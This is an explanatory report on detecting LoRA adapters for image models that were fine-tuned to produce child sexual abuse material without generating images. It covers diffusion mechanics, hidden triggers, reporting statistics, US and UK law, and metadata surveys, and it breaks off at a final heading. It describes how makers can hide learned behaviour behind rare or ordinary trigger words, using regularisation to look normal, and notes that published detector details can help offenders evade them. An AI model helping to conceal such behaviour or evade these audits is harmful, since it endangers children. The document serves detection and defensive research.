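# Detecting unsafe fine-tuning in text-to-image diffusion models when harmful outputs cannot be shown directly

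## How fine-tuned image models are made and shared, and what an auditor must decide

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. Several well-known families, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, have open weights, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model, run it at home and train it further. The general-purpose model that a developer releases is called the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of images to make the model specialise in something, such as one person's face or a style of watercolour. Many hobbyists fine-tune models and post them on sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face.

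Some people fine-tune image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes AI-generated material). Sites that host models uploaded by users need to find these models. Testing a model by prompting it and looking at the images is a problem because generating CSAM can itself be a crime, and the tester may not know which prompts produce it. Researchers have therefore begun to develop image-free audits, which examine a model without generating any images.

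### From noise to picture

Training starts by spoiling real images. In the standard recipe, as Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, set it out, one takes an image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a step $t$ between 0 and $T$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ grows. When it equals 0.25, for instance, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. At step $T$ the mixture is almost entirely noise. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it.

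Most current models do this on a latent instead of on pixels. A latent is a compressed array of numbers that stands for the image, and working on it saves a great deal of computing. Writing $z_t$ for the noisy latent, $p$ for the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, the training loss is the average squared error of the predicted noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, p)\|^2\,\big]$$

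To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it, a process called denoising. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished latent into an image. There is no picture to look at until the decoder runs, so some image-free audits run the denoising network without the decoder.

The prompt enters by way of a text encoder, which turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. The denoising network reads these vectors through cross-attention layers. In such a layer every location in the latent produces a query vector $Q$, and every token produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

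$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. With the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", the parts of the image where a dog is forming can draw mostly on the token "dog". Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that the queries depend on the emerging image, while the keys and values come directly from the text. So a modest change to the matrices that produce keys and values can change what the model draws in response to a word.

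The model usually makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between them so that the image follows the text more closely. It can also run on the empty prompt alone, which is useful to an auditor who doesn't know what prompt to use.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and the result is another large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training leaves $W$ as it is and learns two thin matrices, $B$ (with $d$ rows and $r$ columns) and $A$ (with $r$ rows and $k$ columns), whose product is the change:

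$$W' = W + BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank, and it is small. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers; at rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold 32 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 64,000. The saving over a whole model is larger still, because the adapter changes only some of the layers. Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 25 MB, against roughly 5 GB for the full model, a ratio of 200 to one. (Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now a researcher's model more than a hobbyist's: it accounts for 4.0% of the adapters surveyed by the UK AI Security Institute's Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, against 68.7% for FLUX.)

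People share the LoRA adapter, which is a small file. Making one takes few training images and little computing power, and programs with a graphical interface let amateurs do it without writing code. Offenders find the format as convenient to exchange as other users do.

An adapter works only when loaded on top of its base model. This helps auditors, who nearly always have the base model too and can compare its behaviour with and without the adapter.

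Since $BA$ is added to $W$, a user can use two adapters at once. An adapter trained on a particular dog and another trained on watercolours will, with some adjustment, produce watercolours of that dog. A user can also merge an adapter into the base model, which means adding it permanently to the model's weights. An audit that examines uploaded files one at a time does not test what they produce in combination.

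### Triggers

*DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a method for teaching a model one specific subject. The user supplies three to five photographs of a subject, such as their own dog, and labels each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with almost no prior meaning to the model. Training links the token to that dog, while a second term in the loss encourages the model to keep producing varied dogs for the plain prompt "a dog". This harmless example shows why prompting can miss what a model has learned, since the user's pet appears when the prompt is "a [V] dog" but "a dog" produces an arbitrary dog.

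The token [V] is a trigger, a word or phrase that calls up what the model learned in fine-tuning. The original method updated the whole model, but people now do the same thing with LoRA adapters. The trigger is convenient for the dog's owner, but someone who did not know it could type the name of every breed and see nothing unusual. Africa and colleagues note that makers can also attach a hidden behaviour to an ordinary word. According to Yuan and colleagues, people who upload adapters for sensitive subjects rarely document the trigger.

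### What the auditor must decide

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn formally define the audit problem. Someone uploads an adapter $\Delta$ for a base model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$. For a content category $c$, let $y(\Delta) = 1$ if the adapter's maker fine-tuned it directly on data from $c$, and $y(\Delta) = 0$ otherwise. The auditor must determine $y(\Delta)$ from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta$, without access to the training data or any generated output.

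The proposed solution has two parts. A fixed procedure $\Phi$ reduces the adapter to a list of numbers of manageable length. A classifier $g$, trained on adapters whose $y$ somebody already knows, turns the list into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g\big(\Phi(\Delta;\,\theta_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Much of the research is about the choice of $\Phi$. An auditor can compute it directly from the weights in the file, or run the adapted model on random noise and record its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. The classifier needs labelled examples, but for CSAM very few people may lawfully hold any. Many studies therefore train and test on a proxy, a lawful and harmless concept used in place of the prohibited one.

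The label $y$ records what went into training, while a platform presumably cares about what will come out. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose this narrower target deliberately. They argue that what an adapter can do also depends on how people use it, and that whether the result counts as harmful depends partly on the platform's own rules. A site might allow some adult content but no sexual content involving minors. Direct training on category $c$ is at least tied to the file being audited. However, their definition leaves out harm that arises when users combine or merge adapters, and a yes-or-no label is poorly suited to a training set that is only slightly contaminated.

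Other groups study different problems under similar names. Yuan and colleagues ask whether a model can generate a named concept, and count the concept as present if the model could produce recognisable pictures of it. Qiu and colleagues name no concept in advance and try to discover the main thing an adapter was trained to make. A success rate on one of these tasks does not apply to another, even when the adapters are the same.

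### Specialisation, capability and intent

Harmful specialisation and harmful capability are the two meanings of a "harmful" model that are easiest to confuse. Specialisation means that someone fine-tuned the model directly on prohibited material. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe offenders who make custom models of particular victims; an adapter trained on abuse images of one child is the clearest example.

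Capability means that the model can produce prohibited material under some prompt, however it was trained. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains how a model could have this capability without any illegal training image. A model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and, separately, from adult sexual material may be able to combine the two. The correct answer for such a model is $y = 0$, but this does not show that the model is safe.

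Writers can easily confuse what a model can produce with what it was trained on. In the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe describes the technique developed by Suriyakumar and colleagues as determining whether a model can produce CSAM. The formal task in their paper is to determine whether someone trained an adapter on CSAM.

Intent is a property of the person who trained a model, and an auditor cannot establish it from the weights alone. LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, turned out to contain links to CSAM, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that the training data of early Stable Diffusion versions included at least some illegal material. This can happen without anyone intending it. A person who scraped a dataset carelessly could end up with the same weights as someone who assembled the same images on purpose.

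In 2025 the British company CameraForensics brought the auditing problem to a mathematics study group. In its brief, *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, the company warned participants to separate a model's capability from its intent, because many models can produce inappropriate material if prompted in a certain way, and this does not show that anyone trained or optimised them for it. "Intent" here seems to mean what the model was optimised to make, which this report calls specialisation, and not its maker's state of mind. The company also limited the mathematicians to benign concepts such as food, vehicles and landscapes, and asked for methods that need no knowledge of the training process or the trigger.

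### How much of this material there is

The most quoted figure comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the hotline to which American companies must report suspected CSAM. Reports with a link to generative AI went from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Zewe's article gives the last figure as "more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM". It is nothing of the kind, as the breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) makes clear:

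| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM in AI training data (companies other than Amazon) | over 12,000 |
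| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon's submissions concerned potential CSAM in AI training datasets and carried no actionable information about offenders or victims. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies tick it for a new synthetic image, for a text prompt that asks for one, and for an old photograph found in a training set. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had been comparing its training data with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, using a threshold so loose that a high percentage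 of the matches were false. Pfefferkorn also notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. It is unclear how many of those had the box ticked, so even the 67,000 may be an unreliable baseline.

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, the number that Childlight, a research institute on child safety, uses in its 2026 index. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* notes the researchers' caution that changes in detection and reporting may account for part of the rise. NCMEC itself prefers to cite the more than 182,000 reports that involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. That figure is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, so about four-fifths of those reports concern altering existing files. Only the 7,000 plainly concern generated images, and they make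 up under half a percent of the headline total.

A report can contain many files, though, and companies undercount the AI-generated ones. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* states that its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had marked only about 11,000. The problem is large, but the 1.5 million figure does not measure its size.

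The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, has smaller and more reliable numbers because its analysts assess each image against UK law. In October 2026 it announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year, compared with a little over 4,500 in all of 2025, as Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reported. These counts cover still images only.

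IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* reports 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. If those figures were counted the same way, 2024 had around 7,000 still images and 2025 was a low year for stills, perhaps because offenders had moved to video. Even so, six months of 2026 nearly match the whole of 2024. These figures count only what analysts found, so more searching would raise them even if nothing else changed.

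Neither organisation's totals are counts of models, and none of these figures shows how many adapters specialised for CSAM are in circulation or what share of AI-generated material comes from them.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the proposed detectors give each adapter a score, with higher meaning more suspicious. Suppose a detector has scored ten adapters, four of them harmful:

| Adapter | Truth | Score |
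|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 |
| B | harmful | 0.85 |
| C | harmless | 0.75 |
| D | harmful | 0.70 |
| E | harmless | 0.50 |
| F | harmful | 0.40 |
| G | harmless | 0.30 |
| H | harmless | 0.20 |
| I | harmless | 0.15 |
| J | harmless | 0.05 |

To act on the scores, an auditor has to pick a threshold. At 0.6, the detector flags A, B, C and D. Recall, the share of harmful adapters flagged, is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless adapters flagged, is one out of six, or about 17%, because C is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also flags F, which is harmful, and E, which is harmless. This raises recall to 100% and doubles the false positive rate to about 33%.

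AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Four harmful and six harmless adapters make 24 pairs. The harmful adapter scores higher in all but three (D against C, F against C and F against E), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

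A perfect AUROC means that some threshold separates the two groups in that particular test, but it doesn't determine where a platform should set the threshold for new uploads. Recall is also imprecise when the test is small. With four harmful adapters, each miss lowers recall by 25 percentage points.

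## Why the law and ethics rule out the direct test

The simplest way to audit an adapter is to load it, prompt it and look at the pictures. If the adapter specialises in CSAM, a successful test is a crime in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and having a good reason to run it generally does not excuse it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) finds no testing exemption in American law and one in the law of England and Wales that is not yet operating.

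### The United States

American law depends heavily on whether an image shows a real child. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, because making them involves abuse and circulating them adds to the harm. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Court allowed states to punish people for possessing such images even at home. But in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a minor.

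Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene images of minors in sexually explicit conduct whether or not the minor exists. An image is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. As Mai and colleagues point out, this judgment depends on context, so nobody can make it from the image alone.

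In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these precedents to AI-generated images. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion. Prosecutors accused Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of young children and of sending such images to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to someone under sixteen. They conceded that the images do not depict any actual child.

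The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government argued that AI-generated images of children are different, for four reasons:

- Offenders can use them to groom children.
- They may normalise abuse.
- Banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM.
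- Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a real image is real.

The judges answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that they had to follow that ruling, despite some misgivings about how far the technology has advanced. Two of the three wrote separately that they would welcome further guidance from the Court.

The ruling is narrow and leaves in place the production, distribution and transfer charges, as well as the ban on possessing images of real children. It gives an auditor almost no protection, because testing an adapter means producing images, and usually not at home. An adapter trained on abuse images of one child may also produce pictures of that child, which would bring the test under Ferber and Osborne. A tester could argue that a test image has scientific value and is therefore not obscene, but would still risk prosecution.

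Possessing a suspect adapter can also be a legal risk. There is no federal offence of making a tool for producing CSAM, but Mai and colleagues describe several state laws on such tools. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Tennessee criminalises knowingly possessing a tool designed for that purpose, so a researcher there might be at legal risk for collecting abusive adapters, even without running them.

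### Offences in the United Kingdom

In British law it matters much less whether the child is real. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make or distribute indecent photographs of children or "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI-generated images. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it a crime to possess them. A 2009 law also criminalises possession of "prohibited images" of children, which can be cartoons or other unrealistic pictures.

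Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence that concerns the models themselves. It is a crime to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of", child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which seems wide enough to include a LoRA adapter. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

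The section 72 offence depends on what someone made a model for, which is different from the model's capability and from its specialisation, Suriyakumar and colleagues' $y$. A general-purpose model's ability to generate CSAM does not by itself mean that it was made for that use. Someone who trained an adapter only on lawful images, but in order to make CSAM, would seem to commit the offence even though $y = 0$. Careless scraping can also give an adapter $y = 1$ when nobody made it for that use. A detector of training on CSAM can therefore supply evidence for this offence without proving it. Mai and colleagues consider it an open question how much evidence of specialisation would establish intent, and there are no prosecutions yet to learn from.

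Section 72 provides a defence for people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what they had. It also provides defences for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the regulator of online services. These defences apply to the offence concerning generators, so they would not by themselves excuse anyone who went on to make an image.

A hosting platform is also exempt if it did not know at upload that a user's file was a generator, and promptly removed the file or disabled access once it knew. A detector's flag may fall between ignorance and knowledge, because it gives the platform only cause to suspect. A platform that kept a flagged adapter to study it might have to rely on the crime-detection defence.

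These provisions may not be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but many of its sections take effect only when ministers appoint a date. In the official text of 25 August 2026, sections 72 to 74 were still marked as prospective.

US law already requires platforms to report CSAM to NCMEC, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it. Mai and colleagues note that people still debate whether hosting a model amounts to hosting content.

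### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the 2026 Act allows the Secretary of State to create defences for authorised people who investigate whether a system "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material, or who test whether it may be used to do so. The first activity is close to testing for specialisation, and the second is testing for capability. The defences could apply to the image offences as well as the generator offence, so an authorised tester could in principle generate CSAM lawfully.

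Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only empower ministers to make regulations. Under section 252 of the Act, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational, so a British tester cannot yet rely on it. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

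The government justifies the defence by arguing that safeguards should be tested before anyone abuses a model. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports the complaint that images can currently be removed only after someone has made and shared them. In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson called the amendments vital to protecting the public (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of letting an organisation possess image generators to determine what they can do.

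PublicTechnology also reports the stronger claim that testing will ensure that AI systems are incapable of producing CSAM, but testing cannot ensure this. It can find prompts that get past the safeguards, but it cannot show that none exist, and someone can fine-tune an open model after it has passed.

### Adult images

Most sexual images of adults are legal to make and view in both countries, with exceptions such as obscene or extreme pornography. Researchers can therefore study adapters for explicit adult content directly, and some use them as a proxy for adapters that produce CSAM.

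Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without that person's consent. In England and Wales, it is an offence to share such an image, to threaten to share it or, under a 2025 law, to create it. These offences also cover synthetic images. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalises distributing NCII but not creating or possessing it, and gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the British testing defence would extend to intimate images and extreme pornography.

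For an auditor, the main difference between adult nude images and CSAM is consent. An auditor can test with images of an adult who has agreed to appear, or of an invented adult. Neither option works for CSAM, because children cannot consent and an image of an invented child can still be CSAM. Mai and colleagues describe an audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, who asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images and found that 70% complied. Running the same audit with a child's face would be illegal.

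Auditors of NCII models also face limits on testing, because sampling from an adapter trained on photographs of a particular person may create a new intimate image of that person.

### What an auditor has to do without

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that existing AI safety research makes assumptions about access that do not hold for child safety. Researchers normally expect to be able to inspect data, provoke harmful outputs and share their tests. Kale and colleagues, who are at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, set out who can do what, mainly from an American point of view:

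| | General public | AI developers and platforms | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes (digital fingerprints) of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Even a hotline such as NCMEC, which holds CSAM lawfully, cannot prompt a model to see whether it produces more.

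Most obviously, auditors cannot inspect the model's harmful outputs. Developers usually check a model by red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour before anyone else does. Kale and colleagues report that for CSAM, developers either test a substitute concept or skip the test. They also regard prompting directly for CSAM as illegal in the United States, so an auditor may be at legal risk even if the model produces nothing. Using software to examine the images would spare reviewers from seeing them, but the test would still create them.

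An auditor with access to an adapter's training data would hardly need a detector, but people who upload abusive adapters do not supply that data, and few others could lawfully hold it. The auditor can instead try to determine from the finished model whether a particular image was in the training set, a technique called membership inference. According to Mai and colleagues, it works better on small fine-tunes that have overfitted their data, as many abusive adapters have. However, existing methods do not consistently reach the very low false positive rates that a legal case would need. The auditor must also know which image to look for.

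Some audits use reference images of the suspected concept. For example, an auditor can test whether a model has learned about bicycles by adding noise to photographs of bicycles and measuring how well the model removes it. The equivalent test for CSAM needs abuse images. Kale and colleagues say that companies may sometimes extract embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) from CSAM detected on their platforms and use them to train detectors. For the images themselves, they would have to work with a hotline or the police.

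Labelled examples are just as hard to get, because making a positive example means training an adapter on CSAM. Searching for existing ones is also risky. Kale and colleagues warn that compiling a list of known abusive models can require visiting dark-web sites devoted to child abuse, with serious consequences for the researcher's legal position and wellbeing. A platform can use such a list to block exact copies of the files by their cryptographic hashes, but even a slight change to a file changes its hash.

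If the trigger is unknown, an auditor might want to use a program that searches for it by adjusting a prompt until the outputs approach a target. If the target is CSAM, the search could generate illegal images along the way. The optimised prompts would also look incriminating, and the tester's log could look much like an offender's. Mai and colleagues expect future prosecutions to rely partly on the prompts and filenames on a seized device, and the government's allegations against Anderegg include the prompts used to make the images.

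Prompts may also create a legal problem for British testers. Possessing a "paedophile manual" is already an offence, and section 75 of the 2026 Act, also not yet in force in August, would extend this to advice or guidance about creating abuse images. A list of prompts that produce such images could arguably count as guidance.

Finally, there are no public benchmarks, because nobody could lawfully publish a dataset of CSAM. In most of machine learning, researchers compare methods on a dataset that anyone can download. If two groups instead report good results on separate private collections, outsiders cannot tell which detector is better.

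Publishing details of a detector can also help offenders avoid it. Computer security researchers deal with a similar problem by reporting a flaw to the vendor and delaying publication until it is fixed. Mai and colleagues point out that no organisation coordinates such disclosures for abuse of generative AI, and that operators of abusive services would use a warning to evade detection.

### Is an undecoded latent an image?

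If an audit runs the denoising process to the end without the decoder, nobody sees an image, but the audit still produces a latent that anyone with the decoder could turn into an image almost immediately. It is unclear whether the law would treat the latent differently from the image.

Section 7 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 counts electronically stored data as a photograph if it can be converted into one. Mai and colleagues quote similar wording from Ofcom ("data which can be converted to a photograph or film") and from the US Department of Justice. They explain that such wording stops people from evading the law by storing images in another format, such as a zip file.

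Mai and colleagues ask whether the same wording could cover a model's weights. They see a difficulty because the data in a zip file corresponds to particular images, whereas weights encode a general function. Weights might still count if someone could recover a training image from them, but that seems uncommon. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and obtained only 109 near copies.

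A finished latent is much closer to the zip file, since the decoder turns it into one particular picture. A half-finished latent is harder to classify. At any step $t$, one can use the model's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ to guess what the finished latent will be, by rearranging the mixing formula from the previous section:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

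When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the estimate of the clean latent is the current latent minus about 0.87 times the estimated noise, all divided by 0.5. Early estimates decode to a vague blur and later ones to something recognisable, with no single step at which the data becomes convertible into an image. It is also unclear whether a latent held in a computer's memory for a fraction of a second is "stored".

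No authority seems to have settled whether a latent can be an illegal image. The legal risk presumably grows as an audit performs more of the denoising. An audit that records activations on random noise, as Suriyakumar and colleagues' Gaussian probing does, probably carries less risk than one that completes the denoising and discards the result.

### Harm to reviewers and victims

Even with legal permission, viewing the images could harm the people running the test. Kale and colleagues cite research documenting the emotional harm such material does to content moderators, police officers and data labellers, and list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks. Red teamers may face added strain because they have to think like an offender to find prompts that work.

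Kale and colleagues list how badly this affects red teamers in particular as an open problem. Studying it would require help from AI companies and their contractors, who may have little incentive to give it. Blurring images and automating some of the prompting reduce exposure. Kale and colleagues doubt that automation can fully replace human testers, because image models are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts and offenders quickly find new ones.

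Harm to victims is a reason not to test a model by generating abuse images, even where the law would allow it. Mai and colleagues regard generating a new abuse image as revictimisation in itself. This is clearest for an adapter trained on images of a real child's abuse, because every successful test would make another image of that child.

### What licensed testers could restore

One reply to Kale and colleagues is that governments could remove some of these legal obstacles by licensing a few trusted organisations. Kale and colleagues do recommend secure ways for vetted institutions to evaluate models, but they argue that policy change and new technical methods are needed together.

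Licensing could restore much of the direct testing. An authorised laboratory could red-team a base model before its release, or keep real abusive adapters as labelled examples. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could use section 111 to repeat, on real data, experiments that others have only been able to run on proxies. It is unclear whether section 111 would let a laboratory train new adapters on CSAM to get more examples. The section covers activities "in connection with" testing, and the regulations will have to define what that includes.

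Vetted access for a few laboratories would not let everyone else run the ordinary tests. Kale and colleagues write that thousands of models, apps and services appear every day, far too many for a few laboratories to examine by hand. Prompting would still miss an adapter with an unknown trigger, and the images would still harm the people who saw them. A laboratory that stores abusive adapters would also be a target for theft, and Kale and colleagues mention leakage and misuse among the dangers of vetted access. Legal permission may not be enough either, since by their account police can already generate CSAM lawfully to assess a model but may lack the money or expertise to do it.

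Kale and colleagues' argument therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Licensed testers could check whether a detector works on the real target, but a platform screening its uploads would still need a method that doesn't generate images.

Section 111 permits authorised people to test but does not require anyone to do so. Kale and colleagues want governments to require child-safety risk assessments before an AI system is deployed. Their review of public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators helps to explain why. Nine had a public model card or system card, and only two of those, for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, discussed CSAM. The other developers may have good safeguards that they do not describe, but outsiders cannot tell.

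Kale and colleagues concede that narrow disclosure and assessment rules quickly go out of date and that broad ones are enforced inconsistently. Requiring developers to submit models for testing would also do little about adapters made by offenders, who will not comply.

Section 248 of the 2026 Act, in force since April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services, and those duties might come to include testing. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they publish draft regulations first.

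## What descriptions and metadata reveal

The easiest evidence to check about an adapter is what its uploader has written about it, which an auditor can read without running anything. Qiu and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, moderators on model-sharing sites still rely heavily on this text.

Some of the text describing an adapter is on its web page, often called a model card. The page usually has a title, a description and tags, and it may also give the base model, trigger words and a few sample images. The rest is inside the adapter file. Adapters usually come in the safetensors format, which has room for a text header alongside the weights. Training programs often store settings and captions there.

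### A survey of 63,288 adapters

Africa and colleagues collected the model cards and file headers of 63,288 image adapters from one large, unnamed hosting site to find out how much a moderator could learn from this information. They then proposed a detector that analyzes the adapters' weights instead.

Basic technical facts were nearly always available. The model card gave the base-model family for 98.1% of the adapters. The researchers used the weights to work out the rank for 91.5% (16 was the most common) and which layers the adapter changes for 92.4%, so an uploader cannot misreport either just by writing something false on the page.

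It was harder to find out how someone had trained an adapter, and this depended mostly on the program they had used. One program, which the survey calls Software A, accounts for 21% of the adapters. It writes a detailed recipe into the header, including the learning rate, information about the image dataset, and how often each caption and trigger word appeared in training. Software B accounts for 45% and stores only the base model, a count of training steps and a single trigger. The remaining third is a mixture. Two people could train adapters on the same pictures and leave very different records simply because they preferred different software. (Training settings can also differ between adult and ordinary adapters, a complication for the activation-based tests discussed later.)

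### Recipes that resemble hidden behaviour

Africa and colleagues then searched the 13,224 detailed recipes for choices someone might make to hide what an adapter does. One is a rare trigger word, which keeps ordinary prompts from producing the learned behaviour. Another is regularisation, the extra training DreamBooth uses so that "a dog" still produces varied dogs, which helps the model behave normally when the trigger is absent.

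| Feature of the recipe | Share of the 13,224 adapters |
|---|---|
| Also trains the text encoder | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word, on a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Regularisation | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and regularisation | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

"Rare" here means a well-known placeholder token or a mix of letters and digits. The researchers treat the last row as the full set of signs of a hidden behaviour and conclude that this overt form is uncommon in their sample.

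The 22 adapters with both a rare trigger and regularisation are weak evidence of concealment. If 12.4% of recipes have a rare trigger and 1.6% use regularisation, about 26 of the 13,224 would have both by chance, so the count doesn't suggest that people are combining them on purpose. The combination is also the standard DreamBooth recipe, so all 22 could be harmless.

The small number also does not show that concealment is rare. The search covers only adapters whose makers used Software A and left the recipe in the file. Uploaders control both the header and the model card, and those with something to hide have good reason to remove the recipe. The search would also miss a hidden behaviour attached to an ordinary word, since that would not count as a rare trigger. The survey measured how often people disclose a recipe that looks like concealment, which could be very different from how often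 they conceal something.

The survey may also cover the wrong population. Most of its adapters are for FLUX, and only 18.5% are for the Stable Diffusion XL family. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 models whose creators openly advertise them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. At least 57% of those with a stated base model use derivatives of Stable Diffusion XL. Their creators seem to prefer different base models from the uploaders in the survey, and perhaps different training software too.

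### Missing triggers and chosen samples

A trigger is the most useful thing an uploader could disclose, because a tester needs to know what to type. Yuan and colleagues analysed the metadata of 100,200 adapters on CivitAI and found that most list no trigger. Some of the others list only a placeholder token, which reveals nothing about the subject.

Even a disclosed trigger may not help much. Yuan and colleagues examined adapters in four categories (celebrities, cartoons, video games and films) and found that a large portion of the trigger words are not valid English. They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare triggers with the sample images on the same page, and found that many matched only weakly.

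Wang and colleagues found that 77% of their 23,947 models came with at least one disclosed trigger, with an average of 11 each. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' claim that uploaders rarely document triggers for sensitive subjects. The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues found their models by searching for pages that advertise a prohibited use, and creators who advertise a model want people to be able to use it, so they explain how. This search method excludes creators who keep quiet about what a model does, whose triggers an auditor would most like to know.

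Sample images have a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues report that many uploaders provide fewer than ten, and that the images may be poor quality or missing. Uploaders also choose which images to show, so a model whose page shows only landscapes may also be able to generate other kinds of images.

### Counting models by their labels

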